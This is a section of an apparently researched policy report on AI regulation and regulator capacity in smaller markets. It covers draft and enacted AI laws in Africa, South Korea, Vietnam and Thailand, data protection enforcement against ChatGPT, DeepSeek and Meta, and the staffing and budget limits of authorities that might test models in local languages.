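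Morocco's draft Digital X.0 law, which covers much more than AI, was under review by the government's General Secretariat in November 2025, according to *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity* (Njoya, 2025). CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty* lists the draft's three pillars as data governance, digital identity and the ability of government systems to exchange data. Biometric Update reports that the draft also sets out how public services will use AI, so it could matter a great deal to a ministry that buys a chatbot. But the reported contents don't include a duty to test a model before launch, and they leave open whether a foreign provider with no government contract would have any duties.

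Nigeria adopted a national AI strategy in 2025 and has legislative proposals on AI, according to the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory. In June 2026, Yilma and Mutung'u still listed Nigeria among the countries considering legislation, along with Morocco and Egypt. Most speakers of Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa live in Nigeria, so a Nigerian law that required tests in those languages would cover far more people than a similar law for Maltese or Estonian.

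### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The responsible department called it "a point of departure" and a work in progress, as quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Whitehead's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the draft on 26 April. The draft's reference list included academic sources that don't exist, probably because someone used an AI tool and didn't check the output.

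The withdrawal therefore had little to do with whether the policy was too strict or too lenient, and it doesn't show that South Africa has decided against regulating AI. The main harm is further delay to a law that was due to follow the policy. The withdrawal didn't remove any protection, because a final policy would have guided ministers and future legislation without requiring providers to test anything, and no regulator could have fined a company for ignoring it.

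### Laws in force in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must appoint an agent in the country, which gives the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, someone to contact and hold responsible. Kenya's bill has no such provision.

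Article 32 of Korea's AI law contains the duties closest to the EU's rules for frontier models. They cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold set by the government. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry, but it doesn't need the ministry's approval to launch. Separate duties, such as human oversight, apply to "high-impact" AI in areas like healthcare. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

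The Act doesn't expressly require testing in Korean. South Korea still has good evidence about how models behave in Korean, some of the best of which comes from the *ROK-FORTRESS* study. The country's AI Safety Institute, a public body with skilled staff, carried out the study with Scale AI and didn't need a law requiring providers to run the tests.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since 1 March 2026 and is closer to product regulation. Providers classify their own systems by risk, and a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment (a check against set technical requirements) before it goes into use. An outside body must assess systems on a government list, but providers can assess other high-risk systems themselves. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in Vietnam. If the system must have outside certification, the provider needs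 a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The Ministry of Science and Technology is mainly responsible for the law.

The law itself doesn't require a Vietnamese-language test, but the conformity assessment would be a good place for one, since Vietnam sets the technical requirements. Like Kenya's bill, the law applies its main duties to systems rather than to the models behind them. Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance, so an existing health line has until September 2027.

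Thailand may go further, with a draft law that its Electronic Transactions Development Agency released for consultation on 9 July (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The draft covers developers, providers and deployers, including those abroad, and has a separate category of AI that would need a licence. The authorities could suspend services and order recalls, and companies would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A licence would probably be the strongest of these tools for a small country, because the company would need it before launch, when it still has a reason to cooperate. But to judge whether a model was safe, the licensing authority would need its own tests or someone else's.

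### How the texts compare

| Type | Text and status in December 2026 | Foreign providers | Duty before launch | Local testing | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January | Covered; large ones need a local agent | Risk assessment for the largest models, no approval | Not expressly required | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Binding law | Vietnam's AI law, in force since March | Covered; local contact needed for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Not expressly required | Ministry of Science and Technology |
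| Draft | Kenya's bill, which a Senate committee opposes | Probably covered | Risk and human rights assessments for high-risk systems | Possible through later regulations | AI Commissioner |
| Draft | Ethiopia's bill | Unclear | Requirements that depend on risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| Draft | Morocco's Digital X.0 | Unclear | None reported | None reported | Unclear |
| Draft | Nigeria's proposals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
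| Draft | Thailand's bill, released for consultation in July | Covered | Licence for some systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| Strategy | AU's continental strategy, adopted in 2024 | Not bound | None; impact assessments recommended | Consultation with affected communities recommended | None |
| Policy | South Africa's draft, withdrawn in April | Not bound | None | None | None |

A provider that launched in all of these places today would have binding duties under an AI law only in South Korea and Vietnam. In the others, it would still have to follow general laws, such as those on personal data.

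### Whether African countries should copy EU law

Yilma and Mutung'u believe Africa needs AI legislation but give two reasons not to model it on the EU's. The first is weak enforcement. Many African countries have passed data protection laws but have either not set up an authority to enforce them or underfunded it. They think an AI law passed under the same conditions would also be merely aspirational.

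Their second concern is that European rules are designed for European conditions, such as mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They point out that Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws also drew on European texts, rarely with much thought for local circumstances, and they suspect this is one reason those laws are weakly enforced. They want governments to first find out how companies and public services use AI in Africa, who controls the data, and who is harmed when a system makes a mistake. One of their examples is content moderation, which works poorly in African languages.

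*Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026) makes a broader version of the same criticism and applies it to the AU's strategy as well. Effoduh argues that African frameworks adopt outside models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing, and so preserve colonial-era hierarchies. The EU's influence is easy to find. Kenya's bill refers to the EU AI Act, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, and Tech Hive Advisory sees the EU's risk categories in a proposed Angolan law.

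Kenya's bill supports only part of this argument. The committee's complaint about heavy compliance duties fits what Yilma and Mutung'u predict, but the drafters didn't copy the EU provisions that would have helped Kenya most. The bill has no equivalent of Article 55, which puts duties directly on the providers of the most advanced models. It also has no equivalent of Article 10(4), which requires the data for a high-risk system to reflect the place where people will use it. A country could copy Article 10(4) word for word and still get a duty suited to its own languages and institutions.

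Copying EU requirements can also take little work for both companies and governments. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice already write a Model Report for each new frontier model. A smaller country could require the same report with an added page on local languages, and the company would have few grounds to call this a burden. But the EU report may contain nothing about those languages.

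The main argument for common African rules is that they would give countries more bargaining power with AI providers. A provider loses little by not launching in a country of 20 million people. It would be more reluctant to give up a continent of more than 1.46 billion, about half of them online by the AU's count. Common rules would also spare a Kenyan start-up from learning a new set of requirements for each neighbouring market. Akana and King'ori expect differences between countries' rules on privacy, security and transparency to be a problem as the AU's strategy takes effect.

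Another reason is that many languages cross borders. People speak Hausa in Nigeria and Niger, and Swahili in Kenya, Tanzania and several other countries, so one good set of Swahili test questions could serve every Swahili-speaking country. Questions about local clinics, laws and emergency numbers would still have to differ by country.

The Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force, and providers now replace their leading AI models within months. The AU's strategy includes a quicker option, model laws that each state can adapt and pass itself. Such a law could require every provider to name a local contact, state which version of its AI model it is offering, and list the languages in which it tested that version's safeguards. A provider could meet these three requirements in a few pages, and even a regulator with no AI specialists could check whether it had done so. Each country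 could then add its own tests as it became able to run them.

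## How data protection authorities have acted on AI launches

A country without an AI law can still impose duties on a provider before launch through its data protection law. Many of these laws, including those of Nigeria and Kenya, require an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a risky way. The assessment describes the planned use, the risks to the people concerned and the steps the organisation will take to reduce them. Chatbots collect a great deal of personal data, so the duty will often apply to their providers.

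Data protection authorities have also made AI companies change or suspend their services, sometimes within days of first contacting them. These cases are some of the best evidence of what a national regulator can get a foreign provider to do. But they mostly concern the handling of personal data, and the authorities in the main cases did not measure how safely the model answered in the local language.

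### When an organisation must write an assessment

Many of these laws resemble the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 35 requires an assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Large-scale use of health data always requires one. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and say how it will address them.

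Under Article 36, the organisation must consult the authority only if a high risk would remain despite those measures. The authority then has eight weeks to reply, or up to 14 in complex cases. An organisation that considers its measures good enough can launch without showing the assessment to anyone.

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI. For the health line in the example country, it would be the phone company. The model's provider would normally count as a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The phone company would therefore have to assess a model that it didn't train and can't see inside.

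Section 28 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act has a similar rule. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, an organisation whose assessment shows a high risk must consult the Nigeria Data Protection Commission before it starts. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as a duty to consult about risks the organisation hasn't mitigated, which is close to the EU rule.

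NDPC's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025), which the Nigerian commission issued to implement the Act, is stricter. It lists 15 circumstances in which an organisation must write an assessment and file it with the commission. These include healthcare services, software for communicating with people, and sending data abroad. A health line that runs on a foreign model would probably meet all three. An accredited data protection officer must check and sign the assessment. The directive also covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria.

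Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) has been in force since 25 November 2019. Section 31 requires organisations to assess processing that is likely to pose a high risk, and to submit the assessment to the Data Commissioner 60 days before the processing starts. The *Data Protection General Regulations 2021* provide for an audit of whether an organisation has complied with its own assessment report. Such audits could be useful for AI, because a company can promise a safeguard before launch and drop it later.

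| | EU | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Likely high risk | Likely high risk, or any of 15 listed circumstances | Likely high risk |
| Authority's role before launch | Advises if a high risk remains | Receives every required assessment and advises if a high risk remains | Receives the assessment 60 days ahead and advises if the risk is high |
| Testing of AI tools | Not expressly required | Controlled tests, repeated until results are satisfactory | Not expressly required |

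### Nigeria's testing rule

Article 43 of the Nigerian directive comes closer to a safety testing duty than anything in the GDPR. An organisation that uses an AI tool to process personal data must consider testing it in a low-risk environment and check for "disparate outcomes". If the organisation finds any, it must rework the tool and test it again until the results are satisfactory, or abandon it. After launch, it must keep monitoring the tool.

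A lawyer could argue that this requires a test in Hausa. The directive defines a disparate outcome very broadly, as an adverse effect of carrying out an appropriate task. It also lists "unintended, adverse consequences to the lives and livelihoods" as a ground for an assessment, and the most serious level of harm in its template covers processing that could lead to someone's death. Wrong advice about a child with malaria seems to fit all three descriptions, since the health line produces the advice by processing what the caller says about the child.

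The main problem with this argument is that the directive is about privacy. It requires an organisation to abandon a tool that poses a privacy risk the organisation can't mitigate, and bad medical advice is a different kind of risk. The list of things that can make people vulnerable includes age, health, poverty, disability and lack of education or digital literacy, but not language. It is open-ended, so the commission could add language without changing the law.

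The form for annual compliance audits lists "major indigenous languages" as a way to make people aware of how an organisation uses their data. A phone company could therefore translate its privacy notice into Hausa, never test the model's answers in Hausa, and still reasonably claim to have complied.

It is also not entirely clear when an assessment is due. Article 28 requires an organisation to submit any required assessment before processing begins. Article 43 tells organisations that use AI to file theirs with their annual audit return, which larger organisations must submit by 31 March. The more natural reading is that both rules apply, but a company that launched in April without filing anything might cite Article 43 to argue that its assessment was not yet due.

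### How well the duty works in practice

South Africa's experience is a reason not to rely on impact assessments. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the country's Information Regulator, said in September that the regulator was not convinced by the way organisations conduct them, "if they happen" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*). Her colleague Mukelani Dimba said organisations tend to involve the regulator only when they want to expand a system, by which time it is too late. Dimba wants thorough audits of how companies develop AI systems and how those systems process personal information in South Africa.

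According to *Navigating The NDPA And The GAID* (2025), by the Nigerian law firm Udo Udoma & Belo-Osagie, Nigeria's data protection commission often demands companies' assessments when it takes enforcement action. Under the Nigeria Data Protection Act (2023), the commission can demand documents and sworn statements, and can order an organisation to stop processing data if it has broken the law or is likely to. It can also license outside experts to audit compliance. In principle, these could include Hausa-speaking doctors, but they would be auditing compliance with data protection law rather than the quality of the advice.

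### Italy's ban and fine on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, brought the best-known case against an AI provider. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. On 11 April, the Garante suspended the ban and ordered changes, including a campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT uses data. The trade news site PPC Land has a full timeline.

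The fine came much later. In the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the alleged breaches. The Garante accused OpenAI of:

- failing to notify it of the March 2023 leak
- training its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data
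- publishing an inadequate privacy policy
- having no system to check users' ages
- failing to run the media campaign that it had ordered in 2023

None of these is about how safely ChatGPT answered questions in Italian. Age checks can keep children away from unsuitable answers, but the alleged breach was the lack of a check, not anything ChatGPT had told a child. In 2023 the Garante had also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but that rule covers a false statement about a named person, not a wrong dose of a malaria drug.

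The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for processing that affects people in several EU countries. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It then set up an Irish company, which the Irish authority recognised as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

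The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date. The court disagreed, relying on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, if the lead authority changes before a final decision, the case moves to the new one. The Garante should therefore have sent the case to Ireland in February 2024, nine months before it issued the fine.

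The annulment doesn't clear OpenAI. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum thought the Garante's findings were hard to contest on the merits, and the Irish authority can now decide whether to pursue them. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, PPC Land reports.

A later PPC Land article calls the annulled penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch. That is true only if "launch" is defined narrowly, because the Garante also fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025. The Replika case dealt more directly with safety. When the Garante first restricted the app in February 2023, it objected to sexually inappropriate replies that children could receive and to the lack of age checks. It cited press reports and user reviews but didn't measure how often such replies occurred.

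The temporary ban was far more effective than the fine. It produced an agreed list of changes in 12 days, while the fine came 19 months later and was overturned in court. A country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) couldn't lose a case the way Italy did, because the one-stop shop doesn't apply there. Malta's authority could lose a case against OpenAI on this ground, but not one against a Maltese phone company.

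### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese provider whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked the two companies behind the chatbot which personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

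App stores are easier to influence than a provider with no office in the country, because Apple and Google have a lot of business to lose in Italy. But removing an app doesn't close the website or affect copies of the model that people have downloaded. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian firm could still run one on its own computers.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. After questions from the commission, it acknowledged that it had neglected some requirements of Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek agreed to make changes, and the app returned to Korean app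 stores on 28 April.

Language did come up in the Korean case. DeepSeek had published its privacy policy in Chinese and English but not Korean, and the commission wanted a Korean version. A translation would let users read how the company handled their data, but would not show whether DeepSeek's safeguards worked in Korean.

### Meta's AI training in Brazil

Brazil's case was about training data rather than a chatbot's launch. On 2 July 2024, the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its generative AI or be fined 50,000 reais a day. The agency objected to Meta's legal basis, unclear information and obstacles for people who wanted to opt out, and the use of children's data. Meta suspended its generative AI features in Brazil later that month.

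The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to opt out and exclude data from accounts of people under 18. As in the other cases, the authority dealt with how the company obtained and used personal data. It didn't test the resulting models in Portuguese.

Orders that keep social media posts out of training data could make a model worse in the local language. Losing some posts probably matters little for Portuguese, which has so much other text. For a low-resource language, though, public posts may be among the few examples of how people actually write. An authority may have good reasons to protect those posts, but it should expect future models to understand the language somewhat less well.

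### African cases

Akana and King'ori found few AI-specific actions by African data protection authorities when they reviewed the African Union's strategy. Their examples, from Senegal and Morocco, concern facial recognition, and neither is comparable to the Italian or Korean action against a chatbot.

The best African example of a blocked launch is Kenya's Huduma Card, part of a digital ID system. In October 2021, the country's High Court quashed the government's decision to roll out the card because the state hadn't first carried out an impact assessment. Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan law and technology organisation, reports that Justice Jairus Ngaah found that the rollout exceeded the government's powers under section 31 of the Data Protection Act.

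The people who brought the case didn't have to prove that the card would harm anyone, only that the assessment was missing. A small organisation could therefore make the same argument without any technical evidence about a model. But the defendant was the Kenyan government, which has to operate in Kenya, whereas a foreign provider could withdraw or ignore the ruling. A company that lost such a case could also write the assessment and launch without having tested the model in Swahili.

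### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

Data protection law can affect a launch even when no authority acts, because a company may delay a model or skip a country to avoid legal trouble. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, looked for such cases among 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

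GovAI's researchers used public sources to identify the most likely main cause of each delay or non-release. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready, leaving three with no assigned cause. The 68 cases seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. If so, a model that was late in both places would appear twice.

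These attributions could be wrong in either direction. Public explanations often come from the companies, which would rather blame a regulator than admit a product wasn't ready. But a company worried about an investigation may say nothing about its legal doubts. Regulation's share is large enough that it is probably the main cause of most of the delays, but the exact figure of 56 is less certain.

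Images, audio and live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora, released elsewhere in December 2024, was still unavailable in the EU and UK in January 2025.

Launch delays can also depend on the type of access. Anthropic released the Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU 71 days later than in the United States, when the model ranked as the most capable available. The API opened in both places at once. A European phone company could therefore have built a health line on the model more than two months before its callers could use Anthropic's own app. One likely reason for the difference in timing is that a business using the API takes on most of the data controller's duties for its own users.

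GovAI's figures don't show that people in Europe got safer models because they waited. During a delay caused by data protection law, a company could work on its privacy policy and opt-out forms without running any more safety tests. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, a co-author of the GovAI study, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

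Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that the companies now have better legal teams and more commercial reason to launch widely, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. It found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

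### Why smaller markets may differ

The EU and UK are rich markets with many paying customers, so a provider has good reason to solve a legal problem there and launch a few months late. In a small market, where it has less to lose by staying out, it might never launch.

Smaller countries might also see fewer delays than Europe. The EU and UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. If that is right, the text of the law matters less than what companies expect the authority to do. A provider may expect little enforcement from an authority with a staff of 40, and could launch on the same day as in the United States without worrying about an impact assessment.

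GovAI's data can't show which of these effects is stronger, because they cover no small or poor country. They also cover only the four American companies, so they leave out DeepSeek and other providers. The UK's experience suggests that a country can have a GDPR-style law without many delays if its authority explains early how the law applies to AI. An easy first step would be to publish a list of what an impact assessment for a chatbot must contain, which could include the languages in which the company tested the service.

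### Access lost through US export controls

A country can also lose access to a model after launch for reasons unrelated to its own laws. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations. GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Fable's withdrawal from general use was temporary, and all Claude users can now use version 5.2.

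The 11% and 7% figures cover models that arrived late or never arrived, not withdrawals like these. For a business that depends on a model, a withdrawal can be worse than a delay. If its model disappeared overnight, the phone company would have to close the health line or quickly switch to another model. The easiest replacement might be a small open model it could run itself, but such models did very badly in the Hausa medical study.

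The local data protection authority couldn't prevent this, because the decision would be made in Washington, but it could require the phone company to plan for it. The impact assessment could name a fallback model and report how that model performed in the language callers use.

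## What is known about regulators' staff, money and access in smaller markets

The authorities that acted against ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea are in rich countries. Many smaller markets have similar data protection laws, but their authorities have far less money and fewer staff to enforce them. Kenya's authority has a budget of about $6.7 million a year and roughly 100 staff for a country of more than 50 million people.

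Published figures are patchy and cover complaints more than AI. The performance tables of the Kenyan and South African authorities don't show how many staff could test a model or how many complaints concerned a chatbot. Researchers have to infer some of this from budgets, job descriptions and auditors' remarks.

### Staff, budgets and caseloads

Kenya's figures come from the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, which covers the year to June 2025 and includes the data protection office's own annual report. The data protection office received 860.3 million shillings and spent almost all of it, including 204.8 million on staff. The auditor criticised it for employing only two people with disabilities, "approximately" 2% of its workforce. That implies about 100 staff, although any number from 80 to 133 would round to 2%.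 Kenya therefore has about two data protection staff per million people, similar to the example country, which has 40 for 20 million.

In that year the Kenyan office received 2,071 complaints, registered 6,965 organisations and reviewed 76 data protection impact assessments. Seventy-six looks low for an economy of Kenya's size, even though most of the registered organisations probably do nothing risky enough to need an assessment. The office lists AI among its risks because the technology may lack a legal framework. It published eight guidance notes that year on subjects such as children's data, biometrics and journalism, but none on AI.

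South Africa's Information Regulator has slightly more money. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) sets a budget of R140.3 million (roughly $8 million), up from R110.9 million two years earlier. About 77% of the budget goes on pay. The division that enforces data protection law has R22.4 million, and all but R946,000 (about $55,000) of that is for salaries. The division can use the Regulator's shared legal and IT services, but it would have trouble paying for an outside test of a model.

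The Information Regulator's workload is also growing. Its *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) counts 1,727 reports of data breaches in 2024/25 and estimates 2,500 for the following year. The Regulator completed 66% of complex data protection complaints on time in 2024/25, but its target for 2026/27 is 50%. None of the plan's performance targets for the year mentions AI.

For Nigeria, Digital Policy Alert reports 230 investigations and 7.2 billion naira (roughly $5 million) in compliance revenue, as of January 2026. An authority may have to hand some of its revenue to the treasury, so this figure doesn't show the regulator's budget. Other regulators seem to value Nigeria's experience. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has a section on hosting other African authorities, including Somalia's.

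Outside Africa, Luxembourg's authority received 846 complaints in 2025, 40% more than the year before, and conducted 59 investigations, according to CNPD's *Annual report 2025* (2026). That is about one complaint for every 800 residents, compared with one for every 27,000 in Kenya. Kenya's rate is probably lower because fewer people know about the authority or think a complaint is worth the effort, not because they have so much less to complain about. In South Africa, only 33% of people in a 2023/24 national survey knew about their right to privacy. A small number of complaints about a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

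| Body | Money or staff | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's data protection office | KSh 860.3m; about 100 staff, inferred (year to June 2025) | 2,071 complaints, 76 impact assessments reviewed (same year) |
| South Africa's Information Regulator | R140.3m, including R108.0m for pay (2026/27) | 1,727 breach reports (2024/25) |
| Nigeria Data Protection Commission | ₦7.2bn in compliance revenue, not a budget (reported January 2026) | 230 investigations (reported January 2026) |
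| Luxembourg's CNPD | – | 846 complaints, 59 investigations (2025) |
| EU AI Office | 140 staff, 40 of them on AI safety (before August 2026) | Information requests to more than 30 companies (from August 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100m for the taskforce that preceded it (2023) | Tests advanced models; handles no privacy complaints |

The contrast is greater than the totals suggest because the last two bodies do a different job. The EU AI Office's 40 safety staff can focus on advanced models, while Kenya's 100 staff also have to deal with every hospital, bank and school that handles personal data. The British £100 million was start-up money rather than an annual budget, but it was nearly 20 times the Kenyan office's annual funding.

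*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office as significantly under-resourced for its mandate. It cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the EU needs that many, a country of 20 million can't expect to build a full equivalent.

### The African agenda for AI safety

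*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of African governments' preparedness. It reviews the risks that AI poses to the continent, using the categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and then examines national policies and the African Union's strategy. Its figures on government activity come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and 19 subjects. For each subject, the index records evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors such as universities and charities.

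Under the heading of safety, accuracy and reliability, 11 of the 41 African countries in the index had evidence of at least one of the three, and only Kenya had all three. Africa had the lowest average score of any region, and Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute or office on the continent.

The index's standard of evidence is low. Kenya's evidence includes a passage in its Digital Masterplan on the need for a future AI plan that would keep systems safe. Ghana's is a policy framework that the government was still writing. None of the national examples that Segun and colleagues describe is a test of a model, so the figure of 11 probably overstates how many countries could run one. The index data date from November 2021 to November 2023, before many governments had focused on AI safety.

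The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a summary on the University of Cape Town's website, names only Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as countries with meaningful activity. South Africa is listed partly because of a 2024 policy framework that came too late for the index.

Segun and colleagues propose a plan with five parts:

- basing AI policy on human rights, with particular attention to the people most at risk
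- setting up an African AI safety institute
- teaching the public about AI and its risks
- building an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
- holding an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

The institute and the benchmarks would help most with launches of frontier models, but the institute's first task in the plan is to test models developed in Africa, and most of the models discussed here come from elsewhere. Segun and colleagues also want it to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, but they don't propose a budget or a number of staff. The early warning system would look for harmful content already in circulation, so it could detect a fraud campaign but could not check a health line before it opened.

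More countries have since adopted AI strategies, and Kenya takes part in joint testing with other governments. But a Senate committee has opposed Kenya's AI bill, and South Africa has withdrawn its draft policy. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, November 2026) still found uneven progress and called for attention to institutional capacity.

A country that lacks capacity may be short of people who can test models, access to models before launch, experts who speak the right languages, or bargaining power. More money would help with some of these shortages much more than others.

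### People who can test a model

The evidence for a shortage of testers is fairly good, although most of it is indirect. Kenya's data protection office lists losing staff as a major risk because industry wants the same experts. It spends roughly $16,000 a year per staff member, which would make it hard to compete with a bank or a technology company. South Africa's Information Regulator describes itself as a training ground for the private sector, which hires its people once they have learned the job. Turnover is high in its IT division and in the two divisions that enforce its laws.

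The technical staff these authorities do have mostly work on other things. Several senior people in the Kenyan office are certified information systems auditors, trained to check a company's IT controls. The certification is a useful start, but it doesn't teach anyone to write a jailbreak or judge whether a refusal rate is reliable. In South Africa, the IT division's only performance target for 2026/27 is to put two of the Regulator's application forms online.

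Hiring outside specialists doesn't fully solve the problem. Kenya accredits private firms to audit how organisations handle data, but its data protection office completed slightly fewer audits than planned. The office says this was because some private organisations couldn't afford the accredited auditors. For a national test of a model, the provider or the government would need to pay.

Segun and colleagues also say that a lack of computing power makes complex automated evaluations of frontier models difficult in Africa, which has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. That is true of some tests, particularly those that run very large open models locally. But a tester who uses a provider's API doesn't need a supercomputer, because the model runs in the provider's data centre. Faruna's test in four West African languages worked this way, and a skilled tester could have fixed its weak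 points without much more computing power.

The first obstacle for most small authorities is therefore probably a lack of testers. Even with early access to every new model, an authority could learn little if nobody on its staff could design a test.

### Access before launch

Once a model is on the market, a regulator can usually open an account and test it like any other customer. Before launch, access depends on the provider's consent or on a law that compels it.

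The EU AI Office has the strongest position among the bodies in the table. As Christoph explains, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it through an API or other means, including its source code. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers apply to models already on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend to earlier stages.

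Kenya's data protection office has a right to see only the impact assessment before launch, not to use the system itself. Even if the assessment described a health line's safeguards in detail, the office's staff couldn't ask it a question in Swahili. The office plans to set up a sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new technologies that use personal data, which could eventually give it some hands-on access.

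It is hard to tell how much the lack of early access limits smaller regulators today. A regulator with no staff to test a model has little reason to ask for early access, so there may be few refusals to count. The problem would become clearer if a country hired testers and they had to wait until launch to start testing.

Early access also matters more for some risks than others. To find out whether a model helps with biological weapons, testers may need a version without safeguards, and they need it before the public can use the model. For a health line, testers need to examine the finished product, which often appears months after the model. A regulator that tested the model on the day it reached the API could still report problems before the phone company opened the line.

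### Experts who speak the language

Testing medical advice in Hausa requires people who know both Hausa and medicine. The Frontier Model Forum says people with such combinations of skills are scarce, and the graders in the Hausa medical study had no clinical training.

Expertise in local languages is the one scarce resource that a smaller country may find more easily than the provider. A health ministry in Nigeria can find Hausa-speaking doctors much more easily than a company in California can, but it may lack money to pay for their time and someone to organise the work. Grading chatbot answers also takes doctors away from patients, which matters in a country with too few doctors.

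The problem is worse for very small languages. Only a few Igala speakers, for example, will be specialists in any given field. Segun and colleagues warn that companies may concentrate on the African languages with the most commercial value, which would create a new hierarchy among languages. Their proposal for benchmarks in at least 25 languages would partly counteract that, but Africa has far more.

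Authorities also tend to use their language skills for purposes other than testing models. South Africa's Information Regulator, for example, must publish a guide to the access-to-information law in all the country's official languages. It therefore already deals with translators, but translating a legal guide is very different from judging whether a model's advice in isiZulu would harm a patient.

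### Bargaining power

If a small country passes a strict law, a company may leave rather than comply. The Kenyan office's annual report contains some direct evidence of a weaker form of this problem, in which companies stay but don't cooperate. It lists "the reluctance of data superpowers (e.g., Facebook)" to follow data protection rules among the issues that affect the office's strategy. The office made this assessment when it was new, so it may describe the situation several years ago, and it concerns personal data rather than AI testing.

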